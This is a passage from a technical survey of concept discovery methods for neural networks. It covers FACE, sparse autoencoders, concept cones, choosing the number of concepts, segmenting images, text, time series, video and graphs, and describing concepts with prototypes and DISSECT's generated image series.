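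A small change in an activation can alter the prediction, so a reconstruction with a low squared error may still change the network's answer. In one case, Bhusal and colleagues found that a network classified only 40% of train photographs correctly from CRAFT's reconstructions, although it had originally classified all of them correctly.

Their method, FACE, adds a penalty to NMF for changing the network's predictions:

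$$\min_{Z\ge 0,\,D\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert A-ZD\rVert_F^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\Vert\,q\big)$$

Here $p$ contains the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes given the original activations, and $q$ contains those it assigns given the reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become more different. The user sets $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty. FACE updates $Z$ and $D$ alternately in small steps, and sets any negative entries to zero after each step.

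A theorem called Pinsker's inequality turns a small divergence into a guarantee about the predictions:

$$\sum_c |p_c-q_c|\le\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)}$$

The guarantee is loose in practice. On ImageNet, FACE's average divergence was 0.22, so the total change in the probabilities could average as much as 0.66, out of a possible 2. CRAFT's divergence was 0.24 for the same network, but 0.40 for another network on which FACE's was still 0.22.

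The clearest benefit appears when researchers delete concepts in order of importance and measure how fast accuracy falls. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, repeated this test on 500 ImageNet classes. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a faster fall, FACE scored 0.94, CRAFT 0.81 and ICE 0.55. The network also gave the same answer from CRAFT's reconstructions 98% of the time, so failures as bad as the one with trains are probably rare.

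FACE sometimes finds different concepts from the older methods. For faces with grey hair, CRAFT highlighted the hair, while FACE highlighted facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network really relies on the face. They may well be right, but the deletion test measures something close to what FACE optimises. They did no study with people, and nobody has shown that the concepts remain as easy to understand with the extra penalty. The penalty also needs tuning, since values of $\lambda$ above about 1,000 made the results worse on ImageNet but not on a dataset with four classes.

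Akash and colleagues constrain the factorisation differently, by fixing $Z$ in advance. A language model proposes 25 phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears" for cats, and CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, scores how well each phrase matches each part of each image. These scores form $Z$, and the method learns only $D$. Each concept therefore has a name from the start. The deletion score was 0.90, slightly below FACE's. However, the method can find only concepts that the language model proposed, a limitation it partly shares with TCAV.

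### Why large models use sparse autoencoders

The methods above usually look for about 25 concepts in one class. A language model has no classes to split up the search, and the text it processes may involve many thousands of concepts. Its individual units don't help much in finding them, because a single unit tends to respond to several unrelated things. Any one word or sentence, however, involves few concepts. Sparse autoencoders therefore learn a dictionary that may have more vectors than the activation has dimensions, but use only a few of them for each activation.

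Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the common design. For an activation $a$, the network computes the amounts $z$ and the reconstruction $\hat a$ as

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}((a-b_1)W+b_2)\big),\qquad \hat a=zD+b_3$$

The encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix $W$ to give each concept a score. TopK keeps the *s* highest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. The decoder adds up the rows of $D$ for the remaining concepts, weighted by their scores. Training adjusts $W$, $D$ and the constants $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ to minimise $\lVert\hat a-a\rVert^2$. An older design replaces TopK with the penalty $\lambda\sum_j|z_j|$, which pushes most scores to zero without fixing how many remain.

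This design also has practical advantages for large models. Training proceeds in small batches, so the full table $A$ never has to fit in memory. A new activation needs only one multiplication by $W$, while NMF requires solving a small optimisation problem for each one. The entries of $D$ can be negative, so the method can reproduce the negative activations common in language models, which ordinary NMF can't. The initial training can be slow, though. Poché and colleagues, whose software offers k-means, PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders as interchangeable options, report that small analyses take minutes on an ordinary graphics card, while large autoencoders can take hours.

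Early autoencoders trained on a small language model found concepts such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers". Researchers at Anthropic later found a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge in a much larger model. When they amplified it, the chatbot mentioned the bridge in every answer.

Large evaluations have since been discouraging. Peng and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used an autoencoder's amounts did no better than those that used the activations directly. In another evaluation, asking a language model to include a concept in its answer worked better than changing the concept's amount. After such results, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

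Peng and colleagues reply that these tests all start from a concept that somebody has already named. An autoencoder's reconstruction loses some information, which puts it at a disadvantage in detecting a known concept. They argue that its strength is in listing concepts nobody specified, such as those that distinguish the speeches of the two parties in the US Congress. Concept discovery is this kind of task, so the poor results are less damaging to it than they first appear. However, the positive evidence is limited, and one of the two main examples comes from earlier work by Movva, a co-author.

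### Concept cones

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe geometrically what sparse autoencoders share with the older methods. If amounts can't be negative, the activations that a dictionary can express are

$$\mathcal C_D=\{\alpha D:\ \alpha\ge 0\}$$

This set is a cone that starts at zero and has the concept vectors along its edges or inside it. In the example with tyres and asphalt, NMF's cone is the quarter-plane between the two axes. The cone of the k-means centres is narrower, and (4, 0), a pure tyre, falls just outside it. K-means, NMF and sparse autoencoders each produce such a cone in a different way. PCA doesn't, because its amounts can be negative.

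Concept bottleneck models also fit it. These networks learn to predict labelled concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. Rocchi and colleagues use them as a partial check on autoencoders. If an autoencoder has learned a sensible dictionary, a few of its vectors should combine to give the direction of a labelled concept.

A labelled direction lying inside the cone is weak evidence that the dictionary's vectors are meaningful. On ImageNet, the cone of a trained autoencoder covered 17% of the labelled directions for ResNet50, by squared length, while the cone of an untrained autoencoder with random vectors covered 87%. Random vectors point everywhere, so their cone is very wide. But the trained autoencoder's amounts explained 71% of the variation in the labelled concepts across images, compared with 32% for the untrained one. The cone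 therefore shows what a dictionary can express, but many dictionaries can express the same activations, and the geometry doesn't identify which one has meaningful vectors.

### Choosing the number of concepts

None of these methods determines the number of concepts by itself. Reconstruction error can't be used alone to choose the number, because the best achievable error never rises as *k* increases. With three clusters instead of two, k-means would give the piece showing a tyre on asphalt its own cluster and reduce the error to zero, but this doesn't show that the network has three concepts.

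Many researchers set the number of concepts to 25, the number of clusters in ACE. CRAFT and FACE also use 25. Bhusal and colleagues tried values from 5 to 50 and found that deletion scores improved sharply up to 25 and little after that, which gives this choice some support for the networks and datasets they tested.

A more principled approach is to set a target and use the fewest concepts that reach it. With ICE, a user can require that the network give the same answer from the reconstruction as from the original in, say, 95% of cases. K-means will tend to need more concepts than NMF to meet such a target, and Zhang and colleagues point out that some of the extra clusters may lie in nearly the same direction from zero, which would make them look like duplicates.

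Vielhaben and colleagues set their target at covering half of the class's weight vector. That share is arbitrary, but their results show why a fixed number of concepts, such as 25, can't suit every network. Five concepts covered 89% of the weight vector in one version of ResNet50 and 49% in another with the same design but a newer training procedure. Even 30 concepts covered less in the newer version than three did in the older one.

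Users of sparse autoencoders must choose the size of the dictionary and how many concepts may be active at once. Rocchi and colleagues found that a larger dictionary covered more of the labelled concepts, but the gains levelled off once it had about twice as many vectors as the activation has dimensions. Individual vectors also matched individual labelled concepts slightly less well as the dictionary grew. Allowing more active concepts also improved overall coverage but made each vector a poorer match.

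Changing the number of concepts can also change the ones a user has already examined. PCA keeps its existing vectors when it adds another, but NMF computes a new set each time, so a user who goes from 25 concepts to 30 may have to interpret all 30 from scratch. CRAFT's splitting avoids this, since a user can start with a few broad concepts and divide only the ones that make no sense.

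## How are images, text, signals and video divided into pieces?

A discovery method can separate two concepts only if some pieces show one without the other. This is partly why NMF could separate tyres from asphalt. Whole photographs would rarely meet this condition, since almost every picture of a police van shows tyres, windows and doors together.

Some methods, such as ACE, cut up the input and run each piece through the network separately. Researchers then know exactly which piece produced each activation, but the network has to process fragments unlike anything in its training data. Other methods run the whole input through the network and then divide the activations. The network receives a normal input, but the activation at each position also depends on what surrounds that position, so the region shown to a person may not contain everything that affected the activation.

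### Crops and grid positions

CRAFT's rectangular crops need no grey filling, but CRAFT still has to enlarge them to the network's input size. It places them without regard to content, so a crop may contain half a tyre and some road, or nothing of interest.

In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues use the network's activations to decide where to crop. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. For every photograph, the method groups similar feature maps and averages each group, which leaves three to eight maps. It then runs SLIC on each averaged map instead of on the photograph, picks the segment that best covers the strongest responses, and crops the rectangle around it from the original image. The network processes the crop without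 resizing because its convolutional layers accept inputs of any size.

In one study, 216 people were asked to match an image to one of three groups of images. They scored 95% with the guided crops and 69% with CRAFT's. The crops may not explain the whole difference, because the method also discards incoherent concepts and can merge similar ones, while CRAFT's ten concepts per class sometimes overlapped. When Bianchi and colleagues removed concepts from images in order of importance, the class score fell similarly for both methods, although removing their method's top concept lowered it more than removing CRAFT's. The guided crops were much easier to understand, but there is little evidence that they describe the network better.

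ICE and MCD use grid positions as pieces instead of cutting up the input. If a photograph is 224 pixels wide, each position in ResNet50's last grid corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, although the activation there depends on a much larger area. The highlighted regions look like blocks, and Grobrügge and colleagues point out that they may not follow the outline of any object or part.

### Regions drawn by the network

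Combining several layers gives finer regions. *ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022) aims to show where a concept appears in an image as well as whether it is present. The method enlarges the activation maps of several layers to a common size and joins their values at each pixel into one list, called a local aggregated descriptor. Every pixel is then a piece, and grouping the descriptors produces a mask for each concept in each image. *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023) explains that such a descriptor covers several levels of abstraction and keeps its position in the image. But the masks can look more precise than they are, because enlarging a coarse map adds no new information.

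Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, use similar descriptors to divide one image at a time into regions called Neuro-Activated Superpixels. Before joining the layers, they scale each layer's vector at every pixel to length 1 and divide it by the layer's number of channels plus one, so that layers with many channels do not dominate. K-means then groups the pixels. The user chooses the layers and the number of clusters. Shallow layers give regions that follow edges and colours, while deep layers give simpler regions that correspond more closely to objects.

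One photograph used by Boubekki and colleagues shows a person beside a car. It comes from STL-10, a dataset that has no "human" class among its ten. SLIC follows the edges and separates parts of the person from the car. With five clusters, Neuro-Activated Superpixels put the person in the same region as the wheels. The researchers infer that the person is not relevant to how the network recognises a car.

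The absence of a region is weak evidence that the network ignores something. The person gets her own region with ten clusters, or with five clusters and shallower layers. K-means also divided the same photograph differently when run again with the same settings.

The descriptors seem more informative when clustered across many images. The researchers sorted the activations from all training photographs of birds into ten clusters. One contained heads, tails, eyes and long feathers, along with a watermark printed on one of the pictures. These look nothing alike, so a method that compares colours would not have grouped them. The network may have learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a bird.

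### Object segments: HU-MCD

Human-Understandable Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (HU-MCD), which Grobrügge and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, starts from objects as people outline them. It relies on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a separate network that learned from human-annotated outlines and can segment almost any image. HU-MCD then works as follows:

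1. SAM divides 400 photographs of a class. HU-MCD keeps the finest division of each photograph and ignores segments that cover less than 1% of it.
2. The classifier processes each segment with the rest of the photograph masked.
3. Sparse subspace clustering, the method MCD uses, groups the activations. The average number of segments per photograph determines the number of groups.
4. PCA finds a subspace for each group, again as in MCD.

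The second step is the hardest, because grey filling can affect the classifier's output. HU-MCD instead passes the mask through the network with the image and, after each layer, discards the values that depend only on masked areas. At the segment's border, a filter covers pixels on both sides. Discarding all of these values would shrink the segment with each layer, but keeping them would let in information from outside the segment.

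HU-MCD adapts a masking technique designed to solve this by filling a band outside the border with averages of the neighbouring pixels inside. But SAM's outlines fit so tightly that this filling would turn a tyre into a uniform patch with no visible edge. HU-MCD therefore runs the first layer on the unmasked photograph and only then starts masking. The first filters in ResNet50 are 7 pixels wide, so the layer's output for the tyre includes a narrow band of its surroundings, and the tyre remains recognisable as a round object.

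The band causes trouble when the segment is a background. A road segment with a van-shaped hole would reveal the van's outline, and the classifier might recognise the van from that. HU-MCD reduces this risk by shrinking a segment by the width of a filter if it covers more than a quarter of the photograph. Grobrügge and colleagues describe the whole arrangement as pragmatic rather than flawless.

HU-MCD is designed to resolve a conflict between making concepts understandable and making them faithful to the network. ACE shows people recognisable segments but distorts and discards much of what the network processes. MCD accounts for the whole class score, but nobody had measured whether people understood its concepts. In the HU-MCD paper's matching test, people scored 70% with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD.

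MCD did badly largely because its concepts resembled one another. Participants called 50% of them recognisable, but only 38% were both recognisable and described differently from the other concepts in the question. For HU-MCD the figures were 67% and 61%.

HU-MCD and MCD group activations in the same way, so the new pieces and the new masking probably explain most of the improvement. But grid positions don't always produce confusing concepts, since ICE also uses them and people did much better with it in the similar test by Zhang and colleagues. MCD's concepts may be confusing because it combines grid positions with concepts that have many dimensions.

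The more understandable pieces did not make the concepts less faithful. Grobrügge and colleagues masked concepts in 500 new photographs, starting with the most important, and accuracy fell faster with HU-MCD than with ACE or MCD. When they started from a masked image and revealed the concepts one by one, HU-MCD did far better than ACE and about as well as MCD or better. HU-MCD also found a concept for human hands in the class "tailed frog", presumably because people often hold the frogs in the training photographs.

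However, SAM's outlines do not depend on the classifier, so HU-MCD, like ACE, can miss patterns that cross the border between two segments. In that case, HU-MCD could show that its concepts leave part of the score unexplained, but not which pattern is missing. Its importance scores also require a layer followed only by linear operations, and the researchers tested the method on only ten classes.

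### Text

Text has natural divisions. The smallest unit that language models use is the token, a word or part of a word. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) adapted CRAFT to text classifiers and considered three larger units: clauses, sentences and whole texts. It rejected pieces of one or two words because a word on its own is usually too vague to explain anything. A piece should be long enough to express one idea, but no more than one.

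Jourdan and colleagues used whole texts and sentences as pieces in their experiments with COCKATIEL. For a collection of beer reviews, they required sentences of at least six words, because many of the reviewers' sentences are very short and say little. COCKATIEL runs each piece through the classifier, takes the activation at a late layer, and applies NMF, which requires non-negative values. The main classifier was RoBERTa, a widely used language model whose activations can be negative, so they added a ReLU to its final part before training it on the reviews.

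A sentence that strongly expresses a concept may still contain words that have nothing to do with it. COCKATIEL therefore makes a second, finer division. It removes one word or clause $j$ from sentence $x$, runs the sentence through the network again, and measures how much the amount $u_k$ of concept *k* falls:

$$\phi(k,x,j)=u_k(x)-u_k(x_{-j})$$

Suppose a concept about a beer's appearance has an amount of 0.8 in the sentence "It pours a deep amber and tastes of caramel". If the amount falls to 0.2 without "pours a deep amber" and stays at 0.8 without "tastes of caramel", COCKATIEL highlights only the first phrase. Removing single words gives more detail than removing clauses, but the highlights are harder to read. Jourdan and colleagues recommend trying several combinations.

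One test compared the concepts with distinctions that people make. The classifier had been trained only to predict whether a reviewer's overall rating was above 3 out of 5. In 994 other reviews, people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. With 20 concepts, the best-matching ones covered 58% of the marked text on average, and 41% of what they highlighted was correct. The combined score (F1) was 47 out of 100, compared with 41 for the best competing method, ConRAT. Appearance was easiest to find, with an F1 of 69, and palate was hardest, with 32.

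This is good evidence that a classifier trained on one rating had formed some of the finer distinctions, but the scores are somewhat optimistic because Jourdan and colleagues chose the best concept for each aspect using the same annotations they used for scoring. They also write that COCKATIEL beat every competitor on all measures, but their own results show that ConRAT highlighted slightly more accurately, at 44%. A match with human categories also does not show that the classifier uses the concept. Jourdan and colleagues tested this separately on film reviews, where removing concepts in order of estimated importance harmed the predictions more than removing them in random order.

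Tokens are more useful when researchers divide the activations instead of the text. When a language model processes a whole sentence, the activation at the token "bank" can reflect whether the sentence is about rivers or money, so it is much less ambiguous than the word alone. For their software library Interpreto, Poché and colleagues recommend using the activation of a special token that represents the whole input for classification, and the activation of every token for text generation, since the model makes a separate prediction at each one. They also advise explaining a concept with units of the same size as those it was learned from. Whole paragraphs would be confusing examples of a concept learned from single tokens.

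### Time series: CENDRe

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as the vibration of a machine recorded thousands of times per second. It has no obvious equivalent of a word or an object, and an important pattern may not be visible in the recording. For example, a faulty part may add a faint hum that can't be seen in the raw signal, so engineers often convert a vibration into its frequencies.

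In *CENDRe*, Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026) found only two earlier methods that discover concepts in time series. ECLAD-ts adapts ECLAD to signals, following preliminary results in *Concept extraction for time series with ECLAD*. It groups the descriptors of single time steps and locates each concept by enlarging coarse activation maps. It therefore marks one moment in the signal even when the activation depends on a longer stretch. For each strongly activated unit, MultiVISION selects the whole stretch of signal that can influence that unit, which may include parts the network hardly uses. Both methods require the user to choose the number of concepts, and neither can show frequencies.

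CENDRe, which explains convolutional networks, also starts with one piece per time step. If $a_1(x),\dots,a_L(x)$ are the activations of signal $x$ at the chosen layers, and $U$ stretches each of them to the same length, the descriptor of time step *t* is

$$z_t(x)=\big[\,U(a_1(x))_t,\ \dots,\ U(a_L(x))_t\,\big]$$

CENDRe groups these descriptors in two stages. K-means first sorts them into 50 small clusters, far more than the expected number of concepts. CENDRe then merges the clusters whose centres point in similar directions. To decide when to stop, it calculates a silhouette score for each centre:

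$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here *a* is the centre's average distance to the others in its group, and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the centre clearly belongs in its group. CENDRe chooses the number of groups automatically by trying every number from 2 to 10 and keeping the one with the highest average score.

The next task is to show which parts of the signal make a concept present. CENDRe measures the presence of concept *k* at a time step by comparing its descriptor with the small clusters' centres:

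$$\rho_k(x,t)=d(z_t,\mu^*)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}d(z_t,\mu_j),\qquad d(z,\mu)=\frac{1}{1+\lVert z-\mu\rVert}$$

The nearest centre, $\mu^*$, belongs to concept *k*, and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ are the centres of other concepts. The score is high when the descriptor is close to $\mu^*$ and far from the other concepts' centres. CENDRe averages the score over the time steps assigned to the concept to get $\bar\rho_k$, then computes how $\bar\rho_k$ changes when each measurement increases slightly. The positive changes form the concept's mask in time.

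The same idea gives a mask in frequency. A Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the inverse transform restores the signal exactly. CENDRe places the transform and its inverse in front of the network. Together they change nothing about the prediction, but they let CENDRe calculate how the concept's presence responds to the power $P_f$ of each frequency *f*:

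$$m_k^{\mathrm{freq}}(f)=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial\bar\rho_k}{\partial\log P_f}\right)$$

Because of the logarithm, this measures the response to a relative change, such as a 1% increase in power. If amplifying the waves near 2,000 Hz makes the concept more present, the mask is positive there. The concept stays the same, so a user can compare where it appears in time with the frequencies it depends on. Finally, CENDRe scores the concept's importance to a class by how much its mask overlaps with the parts of the signal that affect the class score.

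Nobody knows for certain what a network has learned from real signals, so Holzapfel and colleagues first used artificial ones. They hid squares, triangles and semicircles, each 40 steps long, in noisy waves of 400 steps. They trained three kinds of network on nine such datasets, 11 times each. One score measured how much of a concept's mask fell inside the true patterns. Another measured whether a method gave high importance to the concepts that matched a pattern. Both scores run from 0 to 1:

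| Method | Match with patterns | Importance of matching concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ECLAD-ts | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| CENDRe, number of concepts set by hand | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| CENDRe, number chosen by silhouette | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| MultiVISION | 0.53 | 0.72 |

ECLAD-ts matched the patterns best, but the automatic version of CENDRe judged importance better. Holzapfel and colleagues offer two reasons for CENDRe's lower match. For each method that needs the number of concepts set in advance, they tried five values and reported the one with the best match, an advantage the automatic version did not have. They also suggest that the networks use only parts of a shape, such as the corners of a square, and that CENDRe's masks reflect this. The second reason is doubtful because the score measures only how much of the mask lies inside the shape, so a mask limited to the corners would not score lower.

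The importance score is also more lenient than it seems because it counts the absence of a shape as a pattern, so a mask spread over the background can match one. This may be why MultiVISION scored 0.72 even though its masks showed no coherent pattern.

Holzapfel and colleagues then hid the difference between the classes in narrow frequency bands. The time masks were unreadable, but the frequency masks concentrated on specific bands. The automatic version scored 0.51 for match and 0.79 for importance, so it located frequencies less accurately than shapes. The other two methods could not be used for this task.

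A test on real machines used two datasets of vibrations from ball bearings. The first, from Case Western Reserve University, covered healthy bearings and three types of fault, recorded by two sensors. One concept depended mainly on a sharp peak near 2,000 Hz at one sensor, and two others depended more weakly on bands between about 800 and 1,000 Hz. Each concept appeared almost exclusively in one class. On the second dataset, from Paderborn University, two networks of different designs each reached 100% accuracy on held-out recordings and relied on the same four bands, at roughly 600 to 1,300, 2,000, 3,400 and 10,000 Hz.

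Engineers commonly inspect this range for signs of bearing damage, so the networks appear to use sensible evidence. But the range is wide and no bearing experts took part in a study, so the agreement is only suggestive. A frequency range is still more useful than a mask in time, because an engineer can check whether a fault should produce vibrations near 2,000 Hz but has little use for a highlighted stretch of noise.

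Masks in time work better for other signals. In one dataset, actors either drew a replica gun and aimed it or pointed a finger, and the signal recorded the horizontal position of the hand. CENDRe found four concepts, all located where the hand moved into or out of position.

CENDRe's results depend little on the number of small clusters. When Holzapfel and colleagues varied this number from 11 to 3,200, it accounted for 2% of the variation in the match score on average, while each run's random starting point accounted for 70%. However, the descriptors rely on a pattern producing much the same activation wherever it occurs in the signal. This is roughly true of convolutional networks but not of transformers, the design behind most language models.

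### Video: VTCD

A video adds time to the two dimensions of an image, which greatly increases the number of possible pieces. A piece should also follow a moving object, which a fixed crop cannot do. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) introduces VTCD, a method that handles both problems by dividing a video into "tubelets". A tubelet is a connected region of space and time, such as the area a hand occupies as it moves across a table.

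VTCD finds tubelets by running SLIC, the algorithm that ACE applies to pixels, on the network's activations. Each point in the grid of activations has a position in the frame and a moment in time. SLIC groups points that are close together and have similar activations, and the target is 12 groups per video. VTCD averages the activations within each tubelet, then factorises the averages from all the videos with a variant of NMF that accepts negative activations. It repeats the analysis for every layer and for each of the layer's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that work in parallel to combine information from different positions.

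Kowal and colleagues compared tubelets with random crops on TCOW, a network that tracks objects even when something hides them. Here they could check some of the concepts directly, because such a network ought to represent the tracked object and whatever hides or contains it. They measured the overlap between the best concept and the true region, as a percentage of the total area that the two cover:

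| Source of the region | Tracked object | Objects that hide it | Containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 3.0 | 31.5 | 43.3 |
| VTCD's tubelets | 19.2 | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| TCOW's own output | 36.8 | 76.8 | 78.2 |

Tubelets were much better than crops in every case. For containers, VTCD came within 6% of the network's own output, but for the tracked object it reached only about half of that output. The network also relied more on concepts from tubelets. When concepts were removed in order of importance, performance fell faster with tubelets than with crops, even when both sets were ranked by the same method.

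Some of the concepts exist only across several frames. For the class "dropping something into something", an action classifier's most important concept covered the object until it fell, and then both the object and its container.

Kowal and colleagues also looked for concepts that different networks share. They compared TCOW, an action classifier, a network of the same design trained without labels, and a network trained on videos with text. If $B_1,\dots,B_4$ are the regions that one concept from each network covers in the same videos, their similarity is

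$$R=\frac{|B_1\cap B_2\cap B_3\cap B_4|}{|B_1\cup B_2\cup B_3\cup B_4|}$$

They kept the most important 15% of each network's concepts and required a similarity above 15%. Forty sets of four concepts passed, with an average similarity of 17.1%, compared with 0.6% for all possible sets. The 17.1% average is not very informative by itself, because the threshold guarantees at least 15%. With so many possible sets, some would also overlap by chance.

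The content of the shared concepts is more convincing. In the early layers of all four networks, the concepts divided the video into regions by position and time. In the middle layers, they tracked individual objects. Every network except TCOW, which was trained on synthetic videos, also had concepts that tracked hands. In later layers, three of the four networks, including the one trained without labels, had concepts that identified a container before anything fell into it.

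SLIC keeps each tubelet connected and compact, so VTCD works less well for concepts spread over several places. The user also has to set the degree of compactness separately for each network.

### Graphs: GCExplainer

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers, and each layer updates that list with information from the neighboring nodes. After two layers, a node's activation can reflect information from any node up to two edges away.

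*GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) adapted ACE to graph neural networks. A graph is already divided into nodes, so the method records every node's activation at the last layer that collects information from neighbours, then clusters the activations with k-means. A person can't interpret a node on its own, so GCExplainer draws each node with all its neighbours within *n* steps, where the user chooses *n*.

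One test used an artificial graph of 700 nodes, in which 80 "houses" of five nodes each were attached to a random network. The classifier had to decide whether a node was at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside the houses. With ten clusters and *n* = 2, the drawings clearly showed houses. With *n* = 3, they also included parts of the random network and became hard to read, although the clusters were the same. The concepts were finer than the labels, because some of them distinguished nodes on the side where a house joined the random network from nodes on the far side.

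Magister and colleagues then trained a decision tree to predict a node's class from its cluster alone. It was 96% accurate with ten clusters but 81% accurate with five, so five were too few to separate some nodes of different classes. The method worked less well on real molecules. The network predicted whether a molecule causes mutations with 87% accuracy, but predictions from the clusters were only 71% accurate. Later work such as *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) builds concepts into the network from the start, which also lets people correct concepts the network gets wrong.

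### Neighbours and displayable pieces

These methods all assume that neighbouring elements tend to belong together, whether they are adjacent pixels, consecutive words or connected atoms. The assumption usually holds, but it makes it hard to find concepts whose parts are spread across the input. For example, a reviewer might write "I wanted to love this film" and explain three sentences later why that was impossible, so no single clause or sentence expresses the disappointment.

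Which parts of an input count as neighbours also depends on how the input is represented. A steady hum runs through an entire recording but occupies only a narrow band of its frequency spectrum. CENDRe can display the hum as a compact region only because it represents the recording by frequency instead of time.

The pieces must also make sense to a person when shown alone. People can recognise a tyre without seeing the van, or understand a clause without reading the rest of the review. Nodes are harder to interpret, since the drawing depends on a value of *n* that does not come from the network. An agent's states may be harder still, because different plans can lead to the same chess position.

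## How is a discovered concept described to a person?

A discovery method returns a cluster of activations or a vector that may contain 2,048 numbers, and neither means anything to a person. Researchers describe the concept by showing real examples, generating new ones, or naming it. A poor description can make a sound concept look meaningless or leave people confident about the wrong meaning.

### Real examples

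Methods usually describe a concept with a handful of prototypes, which are real pieces that express it strongly. For a cluster, the prototypes are the pieces nearest its centre, as in ACE, and for a vector, they are the pieces with the largest amounts of the concept. Most methods also mark where the concept lies in each picture.

Showing people which pixels activated a concept can make it much easier to interpret. In a study reported in *FaCT* (2025), 38 volunteers rated how easy concepts were to interpret from their ten most strongly activating images. Concepts that scored 2.5 or less from the images alone scored higher when a map marked the responsible pixels, especially in early layers. The rating for a "curve" concept rose by 2.5 points on a five-point scale. Some of the overall gain may be regression to the mean, since concepts picked for their low scores tend to score higher when rated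 again. But a curve can occur in a picture of almost anything, so it's plausible that people need to be shown where to look.

The rule for choosing examples also affects what people conclude. *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (2024) compared three rules for the same concept vectors: choosing the images with the highest average activation, the most active regions of those images, or the most active regions in the whole dataset. The rules brought out different concepts. Averaging favours patterns that fill the frame, while ranking regions can pick out small ones.

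Whichever rule they use, researchers normally show only the top-ranked examples, so users can miss what weaker ones would reveal. If the ten strongest pieces for a vector all show tyres but pieces further down show clocks and dinner plates, the concept is probably "round thing with a rim", but the user sees only tyres. A few examples can also make a concept look more consistent than it is. Akash and colleagues followed FACE's leading concept for the class "electric guitar" across several photographs and found it on a different region each time.

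Strong examples may also share several properties. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, describe a sparse autoencoder's vector that responds to birds with pale tail feathers. The vector could also represent the tail's pose, its prominence, or the bird's flight, and adding images with little of the concept for contrast did not show which. Such images can't separate properties that always occur together in the data, such as the presence of a pattern and its density. Generated images were more specific, because the tail became whiter as the researchers strengthened the concept.

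### DISSECT: a series of generated images

A generative model can change one property of an image and leave the rest alone, even if no such image exists in the data. *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses this to produce "concept traversals", series of images in which one concept grows stronger. One series might start from a harmless skin lesion and make its border more jagged while the classifier's probability of melanoma rises from 0 to 1. Another might make the same lesion's colour more uneven.

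The classifier gives image $x$ a probability $f(x)$ of belonging to a class, and the user chooses the number of concepts, $K$. DISSECT trains three networks together:

- The generator $G$ receives an image $x$, a concept number $k$ and a target probability $\alpha$. It produces a changed image $\bar x=G(x,\alpha,k)$, for which $f(\bar x)$ should be close to $\alpha$.
- The discriminator $D$ learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, which forces the generator to make realistic images.
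- The concept disentangler $R$ receives the images before and after a change and predicts which concept number the generator used.

The generator and the disentangler minimise a weighted sum of five terms:

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{GAN}}L_{\mathrm{GAN}}+\lambda_f L_f+\lambda_{\mathrm{rec}}\,(L_{\mathrm{rec}}+L_{\mathrm{cyc}})+\lambda_r L_r$$

The realism term, $L_{\mathrm{GAN}}=-D(\bar x)$, is low when the discriminator rates the generated image as real. The second term ties the image to the classifier, and is lowest when $f(\bar x)=\alpha$:

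$$L_f=-\alpha\log f(\bar x)-(1-\alpha)\log\big(1-f(\bar x)\big)$$

The next two terms preserve everything else in the image. If the target equals the image's current probability, the generator should return the image unchanged. If it changes an image and then reverses the change, giving $\tilde x=G(\bar x,f(x),k)$, it should recover the original:

$$L_{\mathrm{rec}}=\lVert x-G(x,f(x),k)\rVert_1,\qquad L_{\mathrm{cyc}}=\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert_1$$

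Training averages these over images, concepts and targets. Without the last term, the generator could make the same change for every concept number. $L_r$ prevents this by adding up the disentangler's errors (cross-entropy, CE) in identifying the concept from the change and from its reversal:

$$L_r=\mathrm{CE}\big(k,R(x,\bar x)\big)+\mathrm{CE}\big(k,R(\bar x,\tilde x)\big)$$

This needs no labelled concepts, because the correct answer is just the number that the generator received.

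Unlike the methods in earlier sections, DISSECT doesn't use the classifier's activations. It uses the classifier's output and gradients, so it finds changes that affect the prediction but doesn't produce a concept vector inside the classifier. It can't be used to explain a cluster that ACE has already found.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested DISSECT on three classifiers whose correct explanations they knew. The first used 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 computer-drawn images, and accepted an image if the object was red or the floor was cyan. DISSECT produced one series of images in which the object's colour changed and another in which the floor's colour changed.

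The second classifier diagnosed melanoma in SynthDerm, a set of more than 2,600 artificial skin images the researchers created. Melanomas were asymmetrical, jagged, multicoloured or large, and surgical markings appeared on them more often than on harmless lesions. DISSECT found asymmetry, jagged borders and uneven colour, and showed that the classifier relied on the markings.

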